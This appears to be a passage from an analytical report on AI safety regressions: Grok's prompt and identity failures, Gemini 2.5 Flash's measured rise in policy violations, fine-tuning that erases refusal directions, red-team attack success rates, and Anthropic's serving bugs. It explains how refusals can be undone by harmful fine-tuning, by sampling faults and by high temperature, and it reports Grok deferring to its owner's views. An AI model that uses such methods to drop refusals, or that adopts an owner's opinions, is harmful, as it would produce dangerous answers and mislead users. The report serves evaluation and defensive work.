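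Nobody outside xAI can check who edited the prompt in May, how that person avoided the review, or whether the company was also retraining the model. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder took this as a sign of other controls, such as further training, and reports that Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about them.

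AI Futures Project accepts this limit. It argues that publishing the prompt prevents the quickest and crudest abuses, but that a patient company could train its bias into the model instead. It therefore wants companies to publish the principles they train towards as well, and it wants laws to protect whistleblowers in case a published document is false.

A company may also publish only some of its prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally revealed the instructions for several characters, including one meant to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists the prompts in xAI's repository as of November 2025, and the instructions for these characters are not among them.

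### Grok 4 searches for its surname

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, one day after the Hitler posts. Users soon found that it would sometimes give its surname as MechaHitler. xAI explained on July 15 that the model has no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral meme about the earlier replies. In a similar way, when users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

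Removing the faulty code could not prevent this, because the July replies had already spread across the web. xAI changed the prompts again. According to Willison (2025), the new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for information about it. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because some users had told the model to search anyway. Another line required Grok to form its views independently of Musk, xAI and its own earlier versions. This time xAI published the changes on GitHub.

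### Which of the May promises could have caught the July fault

Publishing the prompts could not have exposed the July fault, because the published version did not include the three lines. The promised review covered changes to the prompt, but the fault came from a code change. A reviewer who looks only at the code may not notice that it adds old instructions to the model's input. To catch that, xAI would have had to compare the complete input before and after the update. Even then, a reviewer might have approved the three lines because they look harmless.

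The monitoring team had the best chance to stop the replies. xAI said it observed them on the morning of July 8 but did not say whether the team or users noticed them first. The update had gone live at 11 p.m. the night before, so the bot had already run for hours. Even if xAI noticed the replies as late as noon, Grok kept posting for about three more hours. A rule to switch off the bot as soon as someone confirmed a reply praising Hitler would have shortened the incident but not prevented it.

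xAI's three promises did not include testing the bot before a change. Running a set of provocative threads through the complete system, with all its instructions, might have revealed the problem before release. In July, as The Decoder noted, xAI had not yet published any system cards. Its later *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes a new, more robust input filter and safety tests that use the production system prompt. But the bot on X has its own prompt, which a test of the chat assistant would not cover. Tests done at a model's release also can't catch a later change to the code unless engineers run them again. An input filter might have stopped some of the baiting in July, but not hateful replies to innocent questions.

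### Whether xAI still publishes its prompts

In November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were the only companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that published the system prompts of their chat products. The institute's next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to June 3, 2026. It still credits xAI with regular releases but gives December 2025 as the last update to xAI's prompt repository. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a tracking site, similarly listed the last change as six months earlier. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat systems.

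These descriptions differ mainly in whether leaving an old file online counts as publication. xAI's prompts were still online in June, but the company had promised in May 2025 that the public could review every change. Either xAI made no changes for half a year or, more likely, it stopped posting them.

xAI has published some newer material. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, a programming tool, and Willison found the tool's system prompt in it. The code arrived all at once, without a history of earlier versions. The company has also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to regulators, so it doesn't replace a public record. In August the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released a new flagship model, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6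 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Unless it has updated the repository since June, the newest public prompts for Grok's chat products are eight months older than that model.

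## Gemini 2.5 Flash: a safety regression that was measured and released

Users discovered the faults in GPT-4o and Grok, but Google itself measured the regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lower-cost model in its Gemini family. It released the model anyway and published the figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated June 26, compares the April 17 preview and the general-release version with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The changes below are in percentage points and come from automated tests that Google ran during development.

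| Test | April preview | General release | A plus sign means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | more violations |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | more violations |
| Multilingual safety | -0.49 | +1.55 | more violations |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | better tone |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 | better performance |

A plus sign marks a regression in the three safety rows, which count answers that break Google's policies, and an improvement in the other two. Google distinguishes the two only by colour, with red for regressions and green for improvements, so anyone reading a black-and-white copy could mistake the whole column for improvements. Google describes the changes as absolute, so an increase of 8.7% means that the test marked about nine more answers in every hundred as violations, not that violations grew by 8.7%.

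Google's model card leaves out the rates themselves. If Gemini 2.0 Flash broke policy on 2% of the prompts, the new model did so on 10.7%, more than five times as often. If the old rate was 30%, the new one was 38.7%, less than a third higher. The card doesn't give the number of prompts or margins of error, so readers can't tell how much of each change could be due to chance. It also doesn't break the results down by policy. Google's policies cover subjects as different as child sexual abuse, instructions for dangerous activities and unsound medical advice, and the same increase would matter far more in some than in others.

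Google had already faced similar complaints about the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported that at least one AI governance expert had called the safety information in that model's card "meager". Google replied that a more detailed technical report would follow.

The April preview already had 30.1 of the 33.5 points gained in instruction following. Between April and June the model gained the other 3.4 points, while text violations rose by 4.6 points and image violations by 3.3. Google doesn't explain what changed in between, and some of the difference may be noise. But if better instruction following caused the extra violations, a small improvement after April made the model considerably less safe.

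### Google's case for releasing the model

Google trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and expected them to answer some prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. That is a reasonable aim, since refusing too often is also a fault. Even after the change, the model card lists a tendency to sound "preachy" as a limitation.

Staff also reviewed flagged answers by hand and concluded that the overwhelming majority were either harmless answers that the automated grader had wrongly marked as violations or violations that were not egregious. The non-egregious violations came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative writing such as historical fiction.

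False positives alone can raise the measured violation rate when a new model refuses less often. Suppose a grader never errs on a refusal but wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. On 1,000 prompts, an old model that refuses 800 and answers 200 harmlessly gets 20 flags. A new model that refuses 500 and answers 500 harmlessly gets 50. The measured violation rate rises from 2% to 5%, although neither model has written anything harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses less than its predecessor, so its measured rate would be prone to this error.

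Automated graders do have trouble with such answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to grade the same answers from 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The two graders agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on how often it gave harmful answers (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, one grader rated 0.11% of answers harmful and the other 1.12%. They disagreed most about answers that contained disclaimers or indirect help.

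Al Hasan and Biswas also report that one of them checked 50 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with one grader 47 times and the other 41 times. Those numbers can't be right as described, because a person can agree with only one of two graders who disagree, so the counts should total at most 50. The check therefore doesn't establish which grader was more accurate.

So Google's explanation is plausible, but its wording combines false positives, which aren't violations, with answers that break the policy without being egregious, such as a hateful speech. The card doesn't give the share of the losses that were false positives. And because the reviewers looked only at flagged answers, they could remove false alarms but could not find harmful answers that the grader had missed.

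Google's stronger argument rests on separate tests it calls assurance evaluations. People outside the development team run them and keep the prompts from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass. In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed similarly to 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that makes release decisions, reviews data from these tests, so the approval didn't depend only on the disappointing development figures. But Google published no numbers for the assurance tests either. "Similar" could mean no change or a rise of several points, depending on how much change the evaluators tolerate, and Google doesn't explain in the card why the two kinds of test gave such different impressions.

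To let others check its defence, Google would have to publish, for each model and each policy, how many prompts it used, how many answers the grader flagged and how many of those human reviewers confirmed as violations. The reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer. They would also need to read a random sample of unflagged answers from both models to estimate how many violations the grader misses. For the held-out tests, publishing the two violation rates and their margins of error would help a lot, because a test with too few prompts can miss a small rise. An outside laboratory could also run its own prompts on both models if Google still offered the old one.

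Google had a relevant test, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Google saw the results get worse and judged the failures acceptable, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why new training can undo old refusals

A language model uses the same weights to write a bread recipe and to refuse a request, so training that changes them for one purpose can affect the other. If a novelist asks for a speech by a bigot in the 1930s, instruction-following training rewards the model for writing it, while safety training may reward the model for toning it down or declining. If a vendor adds many examples of compliance without enough refusals to balance them, the model may comply more often with harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

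Google's model card lists the training methods, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but doesn't give the weight of each kind of example, so it isn't enough to confirm that this is what happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Experiments on smaller models, though, show how easily refusals can disappear.

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the person doing it didn't intend to. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) starts from that finding and looks for the cause inside the model.

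As a model processes text, each of its layers produces hidden states, long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research had found that a few directions in this space play a large part in refusals. A harmful request normally moves the hidden state along those directions, and the model then refuses. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimated the directions in a safety-trained model, fine-tuned it on 10 harmful examples and tracked what changed. Harmful requests no longer moved the hidden state as far along the old directions, and the directions themselves shifted. A growing part of the change from each training step also ran along the refusal directions. The attack success rate rose as this happened.

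After fine-tuning on those 10 examples with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 69% to 75% of the prompts in three public test sets. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, did so for 67.5% to 74%.

RefusalGuard, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to protect the refusal directions. It leaves the original weights alone and trains small edits to the hidden states. Let δ be the edit to a hidden state, and let P be the projection onto the refusal directions, so that Pδ is the part of the edit that lies along them. Averaged over the training text, the method minimises

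task loss + λ‖Pδ‖²

where the task loss measures errors on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a simplified space with only two dimensions, suppose that refusals depend on the horizontal direction and that δ = (-3, 4). Then Pδ = (-3, 0), and the penalty is 9λ. The vertical part of the edit costs nothing, so training can keep it while the penalty shrinks the horizontal part. The whole edit has length 5, of which the horizontal part has length 3. The researchers' measure of interference with refusals would therefore be 3/5, or 60%.

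With this penalty, the attack success rate after the same 10 harmful examples was at most 2% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Both models did worse with RefusalGuard than with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama solved 67% instead of 76%, and Gemma solved 60% instead of 70.5%. Part of that gap may come from the different way RefusalGuard changes the model rather than from the penalty, but the result suggests that some changes useful for a new task lie along the directions that refusals need.

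Deliberately training a model on harmful examples is closer to sabotage than to a product update, and a vendor would normally include refusals in its training data. The method also needs an existing model whose refusal directions it can preserve. A vendor that trains a new base model has no such directions and must teach the refusals again. The old model's refusals will then reappear only if the new training examples cover them or generalise to them.

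### Appen's comparison of eight models

If new training often makes models answer requests they used to refuse, newer models from other vendors should show the same pattern. Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data for AI training, tested this with a fixed set of prompts. Their paper, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026), reported higher attack success rates for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

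The 726 prompts came from 26 professional testers, who wrote 363 requests, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. The testers asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. One asked for a pop singer's home address and told the model not to object on grounds of privacy. The researchers sent the prompts through the API, one message at a time, to four models and later to their successors. People then rated how harmful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 82,256 ratings. An attack counted as successful when the rating was 2 ("mildly harmful") or higher.

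The paper gives inconsistent figures for the older models. Its results section puts the success rate on text prompts at 4.3% for GPT-4o and 26.2% for GPT-5, but then states that the rate fell by 4%. Appendix D.1 instead lists GPT-4o at 30% on text and 9% with images, and GPT-5 at 26% and 27%. Those changes of -4 and +18 percentage points match the ones stated in the main text. The appendix also matches the stated overall changes for all four families: +8 points for GPT, +10 for Claude, -7 for Mistral's Pixtral models and -5 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

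*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first phase of the same project, also supports the appendix. It gave overall rates of 19% for GPT-4o and about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The lower rates in the February results section are therefore probably mistakes, and they make the increases look much larger than they were. The appendix is itself slightly inconsistent, since it lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 9% but its counts of individual ratings give 10.7%. Using 10.7% would make Claude's increase about 8 points instead of 10.

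The increase in successful attacks on GPT-5 comes mostly from responses rated "mildly harmful", whose share rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5. The share rated "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. If only a rating of 3 or more counted as a successful attack, GPT-5's attack success rate would be 12.7%, lower than GPT-4o's 15.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate would still be higher than its predecessor's, at 8.2% against 5.7%.

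The newer models also gave far fewer flat refusals. Raters marked 62.8% of GPT-4o's answers as flat refusals, such as "I can't help with that", but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. For Claude, the share fell from 12.9% to 1.4%. The drop between the OpenAI models fits the company's move to safe-completions with GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's answers were harmless, but a careful, general answer about a crime gives a rater more to object to than a one-line refusal.

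Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, apparently with no overlap. The researchers' statistical analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others, but without raters in common it could not fully separate the effect of a stricter panel from that of more harmful models.

A follow-up from May 2026, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues), compared answers in English and Mexican Spanish, using the same prompts and the four newer models. Because the study had nine Spanish-speaking raters, it kept only nine of the 12 English-speaking raters, matched to the Spanish speakers by age and gender. When only those nine English-speaking raters are counted, most of the increase for GPT and Claude disappears. The table gives success rates in English. The rates for the older models and the full panel are calculated from the rating counts in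 the February paper.

| Older and newer model | Older model | Newer model, 12 raters | Newer model, 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 33.9% | 31.2% |

The two papers seem to use the same English ratings, since each rater judged all 2,904 answers in both. If so, the three omitted raters must have judged about 52% of GPT-5's answers harmful, while the other nine averaged 18%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 43% and 11%. The three were not necessarily wrong, since raters in the February study disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. But that judgment also determines whether an attack counts as successful, so the reported decline in safety depends heavily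 on how these three people made it.

The attack success rate in English barely changed between GPT-4o (19.2%) and GPT-5 (18.1%). Ford and colleagues concluded in May that success rates had fallen in three of the four families, including GPT, but they overstated GPT's improvement by comparing GPT-4o's English rate with the average of GPT-5's English and Spanish rates, 14.7%. The February and May papers together give no firm evidence that GPT or Claude became easier or harder to attack with these prompts.

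The May study also found that results varied more between prompts than between models. A vendor can therefore change the measured violation rate considerably by replacing part of its test set, without changing the model.

### Whether refusal habits persist within a model family

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, also from May 2026, suggests that refusal behavior stays much the same across generations of a developer's models. It covers more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four public test sets. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of statements about demographic groups, three generations of small Llama models gave harmful answers to at most 0.11% of the harmful prompts. The Llama models also refused harmless prompts more often than the Qwen models, which refused few in any generation. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that a developer's post-training affects refusal behavior more than the model's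 size or design does.

The detailed results vary more than this summary suggests. On ToxiGen, Llama 2 refused 6.6% of harmless prompts, Llama 3 refused 17.1%, and Llama 3.1 refused 8.6%. On OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless requests that look risky, the refusal rate fell from 11.1% for Llama 3 to 3.7% for Llama 3.1. The tests for stability also were not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful answers), because each family had so few generations.

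The audit also leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose weights are not public, so it can't rule out an increase like the one Google measured. A model family can stay generally strict or permissive while one release moves by several points, as Llama 3 did.

Another of the audit's results is relevant to Google's explanation. Across the 21 models, over-refusal rates had almost no correlation with harmful-answer rates (-0.032). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

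A model can therefore be willing to help without being unsafe, and better instruction following doesn't have to bring more violations. But a comparison of finished models from many developers can't show what happens when one developer trains one model to follow instructions more closely. In the short run, that developer may well have to accept more violations or put more time into safety training.

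### Google's later model cards

Google's next Flash models did better on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) reported text violations 3.1 points lower than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) reported a further fall of 3.9 points, with no change in image violations. Together, these declines would cancel 7.0 points of the 8.7-point regression Google measured in 2025. This sum is only a rough indication, because Google revises its tests and warns readers not to compare figures from different cards.

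Changes since then have been small and mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, reports text violations 1.17 points higher than for Gemini 3.6 Flash, multilingual violations 0.48 points lower and no change in image violations. In the more expensive Pro line, the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the new model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety, but the card reports a 0.10-point increase in text violations, which may be noise but isn't an improvement. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google DeepMind's online index, *Model cards*.

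The cards have also become easier to read. Those from May and August 2026 report unjustified refusals alongside violations, so readers can see whether a model became safer only by refusing more. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.8 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.84 for 3.7 Flash. The August model did slightly worse on both text violations and unjustified refusals, which a simple trade-off between them would not predict. The August card also marks each result "lower is better" or "higher is better", which removes the confusion over plus signs.

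Google's defence has changed less. In both cards it says, in identical words, that manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. In the May table, only the result for unjustified refusals had worsened, so the sentence reads more like standard text than a finding about that model. Neither card gives the underlying violation rates. An increase of 1.17 points would be minor for a model that already failed on 20% of the prompts, but would more than double the violations of one that failed on 1%.

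## Claude, August and September 2025: faults in the software that runs the model

In August 2025, some users of Claude began to get worse answers. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three faults in the software that runs the models, rather than to the models' weights. The faults led to broken code, stray foreign characters and generally weaker answers. Anthropic reported no case in which Claude answered a request it should have refused, but refusals pass through the same software as every other answer, so a similar fault could weaken them too. Anthropic also explained in unusual detail why it took weeks to find the faults.

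### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and each kind needs its own optimisations. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's apps and API, or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The first fault was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic did not explain why. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18%.

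The routing was also "sticky", meaning the software tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests are misrouted. If each request is routed independently at random, more than half of the people get the wrong server at least once, but usually only once or twice. If the routing is completely sticky, eight people get the wrong server every time and the other 992 never do. The actual routing fell between these extremes. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others.

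On August 25, a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips caused a different fault. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

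In its first public notice, which Willison quotes, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of its serving software. The dates match those of the stray-character fault. If the notice describes the same fault, Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 4.1 but left it in place for Sonnet 4 for several more days, which suggests that the company had not yet worked out what was wrong.

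The most complicated fault affected how the software picks each word. Once Claude has computed the probabilities for the next token, the software applies a rule called top-p sampling. It keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99 or 0.999, then picks one of them at random. This prevents nonsense by excluding very unlikely tokens. Sorting the probabilities takes time because a large model runs across many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate search for the most likely tokens. Any mistakes should have involved only the least likely tokens.

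In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. At zero, the software should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in a more precise 32-bit format. In a simplified example, one step might record the highest probability as 0.904 and another might record it as 0.9037. If the software then kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.904, it would drop the most likely one.

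In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26), Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate search. With certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), the search returned completely wrong results, and the most likely token could go missing again. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the search and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

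Anthropic confirmed this bug only in Haiku 3.5, where it reversed the change on September 4. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search, which made the models slightly less efficient to run.

### How a missing word could undo a refusal

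Suppose a model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 94% of the time, "Sydney" 4%, "Melbourne" 1% and other words 1%. If the software loses "Canberra", it scales the remaining 6% up to 100%, and "Sydney" rises to 67%. In general, if the lost word had probability p, the software divides every other probability by 1 - p, so the more probable the lost word was, the more the alternatives rise.

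The next table applies this to the first word of an answer to a harmful request. The numbers are invented. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, while "Sure" and "Here" begin answers that comply.

| First word | Normal | "I" goes missing | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 96% | 0% | 76% |
| Sorry | 3% | 75% | 13.5% |
| Sure | 0.8% | 20% | 7% |
| Here | 0.2% | 5% | 3.5% |

Without "I", the chance of a compliant opening rises from 1% to 25%. Losing "I" would hardly matter if nearly all the alternatives were other ways to decline, but most answers would begin by complying if "Sure" were the second most likely word. A top-p threshold of 0.99 would normally exclude "Sure" and "Here", because "I" and "Sorry" already add up to 99%. It might not exclude them if the software applies the threshold after "I" disappears.

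Anthropic did not report that a fault like this could undo refusals, but earlier research gives this inference some support. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had changed Llama and Gemma models much more in the first few tokens of an answer than in later ones. Even a base model without safety training is likely to continue safely if its answer starts with words such as "I cannot". Safety training may therefore give less protection when an answer starts differently.

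### What experiments on refusals suggest

Raising the temperature is a milder way to disturb the choice of words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher T makes unlikely words more likely. At T = 2, the chance of a compliant opening is about 10%, as the last column of the table shows.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open models refused at temperature zero and tried them again at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still refusals. But when the researchers drew ten answers per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. (Such an answer isn't necessarily harmful.)

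One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, began 87 of its 91 refusals on a set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its answers departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those, or roughly 21% of all answers, no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet about 93% of its answers to the refused prompts in the same test set were still refusals, so most answers with an unfamiliar opening must also have been refusals.

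The same paper suggests why. A simple classifier given the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt could predict almost perfectly whether the model would refuse. The tendency to refuse is therefore present before the model writes its first word, and it can survive an unusual start. Losing the most likely word could undo a refusal, but in most cases it probably would not.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, does not always make them more harmful either. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 and with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) on different runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share that changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature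 1. But the models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers, perhaps because more answers were incoherent. Verdicts varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and the least for the 15 prompts about self-harm.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the evidence closest to Anthropic's case. Its tests kept the prompt, the weights and a temperature of zero the same, and varied how the serving software grouped requests into batches. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such tiny differences can change whether a model refuses or complies when the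 two are almost equally likely.

In three small models, automated scoring found that the batch changed 0.51% of safety results. One reviewer checked 63 suspected changes by hand and confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspect cases. With the standard software, 22 changed, and with software designed to give the same result at any batch size, none did. In a larger set of 15 models, 159 results changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

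These experiments show that serving conditions alone can change whether a model refuses, at least in models much smaller than Claude. None of the experiments removed the most likely word, however. A fault like Anthropic's would probably have turned some refusals into compliance, but only in a small share of the affected requests. An output classifier might still have caught the harmful answers, unless the fault also affected the classifier.

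### Why it took Anthropic weeks

Faults that lower quality without an error message are common in this kind of software. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied five programs for running language models and found that over 35% of bugs caused no crash. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved cases of silent errors in two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. In one vLLM case, a bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. When asked to total a sandwich order, the model correctly worked out items costing $15, $3 and $2, then added them as 15 + 15 + 15. It finally answered $100 instead of $29. An engineer who saw only this answer might easily have blamed the model instead of the software running it.

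Gu and colleagues could find such bugs by running the same model in a slower, trusted program and looking for the first step where the two programs' results differed. Their automated tool identified the right component on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, but someone has to suspect a fault before using it.

Anthropic received complaints from early August but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers, according to The Decoder, and some speculated that the company was deliberately limiting the models. Anthropic then opened an investigation. Complaints spiked on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two because the change had looked routine.

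Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations were too noisy to show the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A programming task may still pass its tests if the model corrects a syntax error, even though the user has had to wait and read through the error and the correction. Averages also easily hide faults that affect only a small share of traffic.

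Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The symptoms also differed by platform. A Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's API might have encountered the routing error, stray characters or both, while a Bedrock user could have encountered only the routing error, and rarely. Together, the complaints looked like random decline with no single cause.

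In *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for the reports that eventually helped it isolate the bugs. Such reports would be less help with a fault in refusals, because someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has little reason to report it. Anthropic does not say how the model scored on its safety evaluations while the faults were active. Refusals may have held up, or the tests may have been too insensitive to show a change.

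### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, users again complained for weeks before Anthropic found the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced the problems to three changes in the product built around the model. The API and the software that runs the model were unaffected, so the bugs of 2025 had not returned.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change and let them switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, it reversed the change on April 7.

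On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it do so at every later turn as well, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

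The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

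On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed parts of the prompt to measure their effect, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

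InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quotes the words "short and concise", which don't appear in the line that Anthropic published, so they may belong to a different instruction.

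### What Anthropic promised each time

| Problem | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations missed the faults | Evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software | A broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt |
| Tests differed from real use | Continuous quality evaluations on the live systems | More staff using the exact public version of Claude Code |
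| Causes were hard to trace | Better tools for investigating user reports without harming privacy | Continued ablations of the prompt, and better tools for reviewing code and prompt changes |
| Faulty changes reached users | A test for unexpected characters before deployment | Longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence |

Anthropic's promises shifted from mostly the servers in 2025 to the product in 2026. Continuous tests on the live servers would probably not have caught the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because automated tests rarely leave a session idle for an hour before continuing it. More sensitive evaluations might have caught the problem with the brevity line, since a wider set of evaluations later caught it. Anthropic's tests had worked for reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss.

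The 2026 promises are more specific about when tests must run, but not all of them would have helped in 2025. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but this did not stop the faults. A longer trial might have revealed the stray characters. It would have helped less with the routing error, which grew much worse three weeks later because of a separate change.

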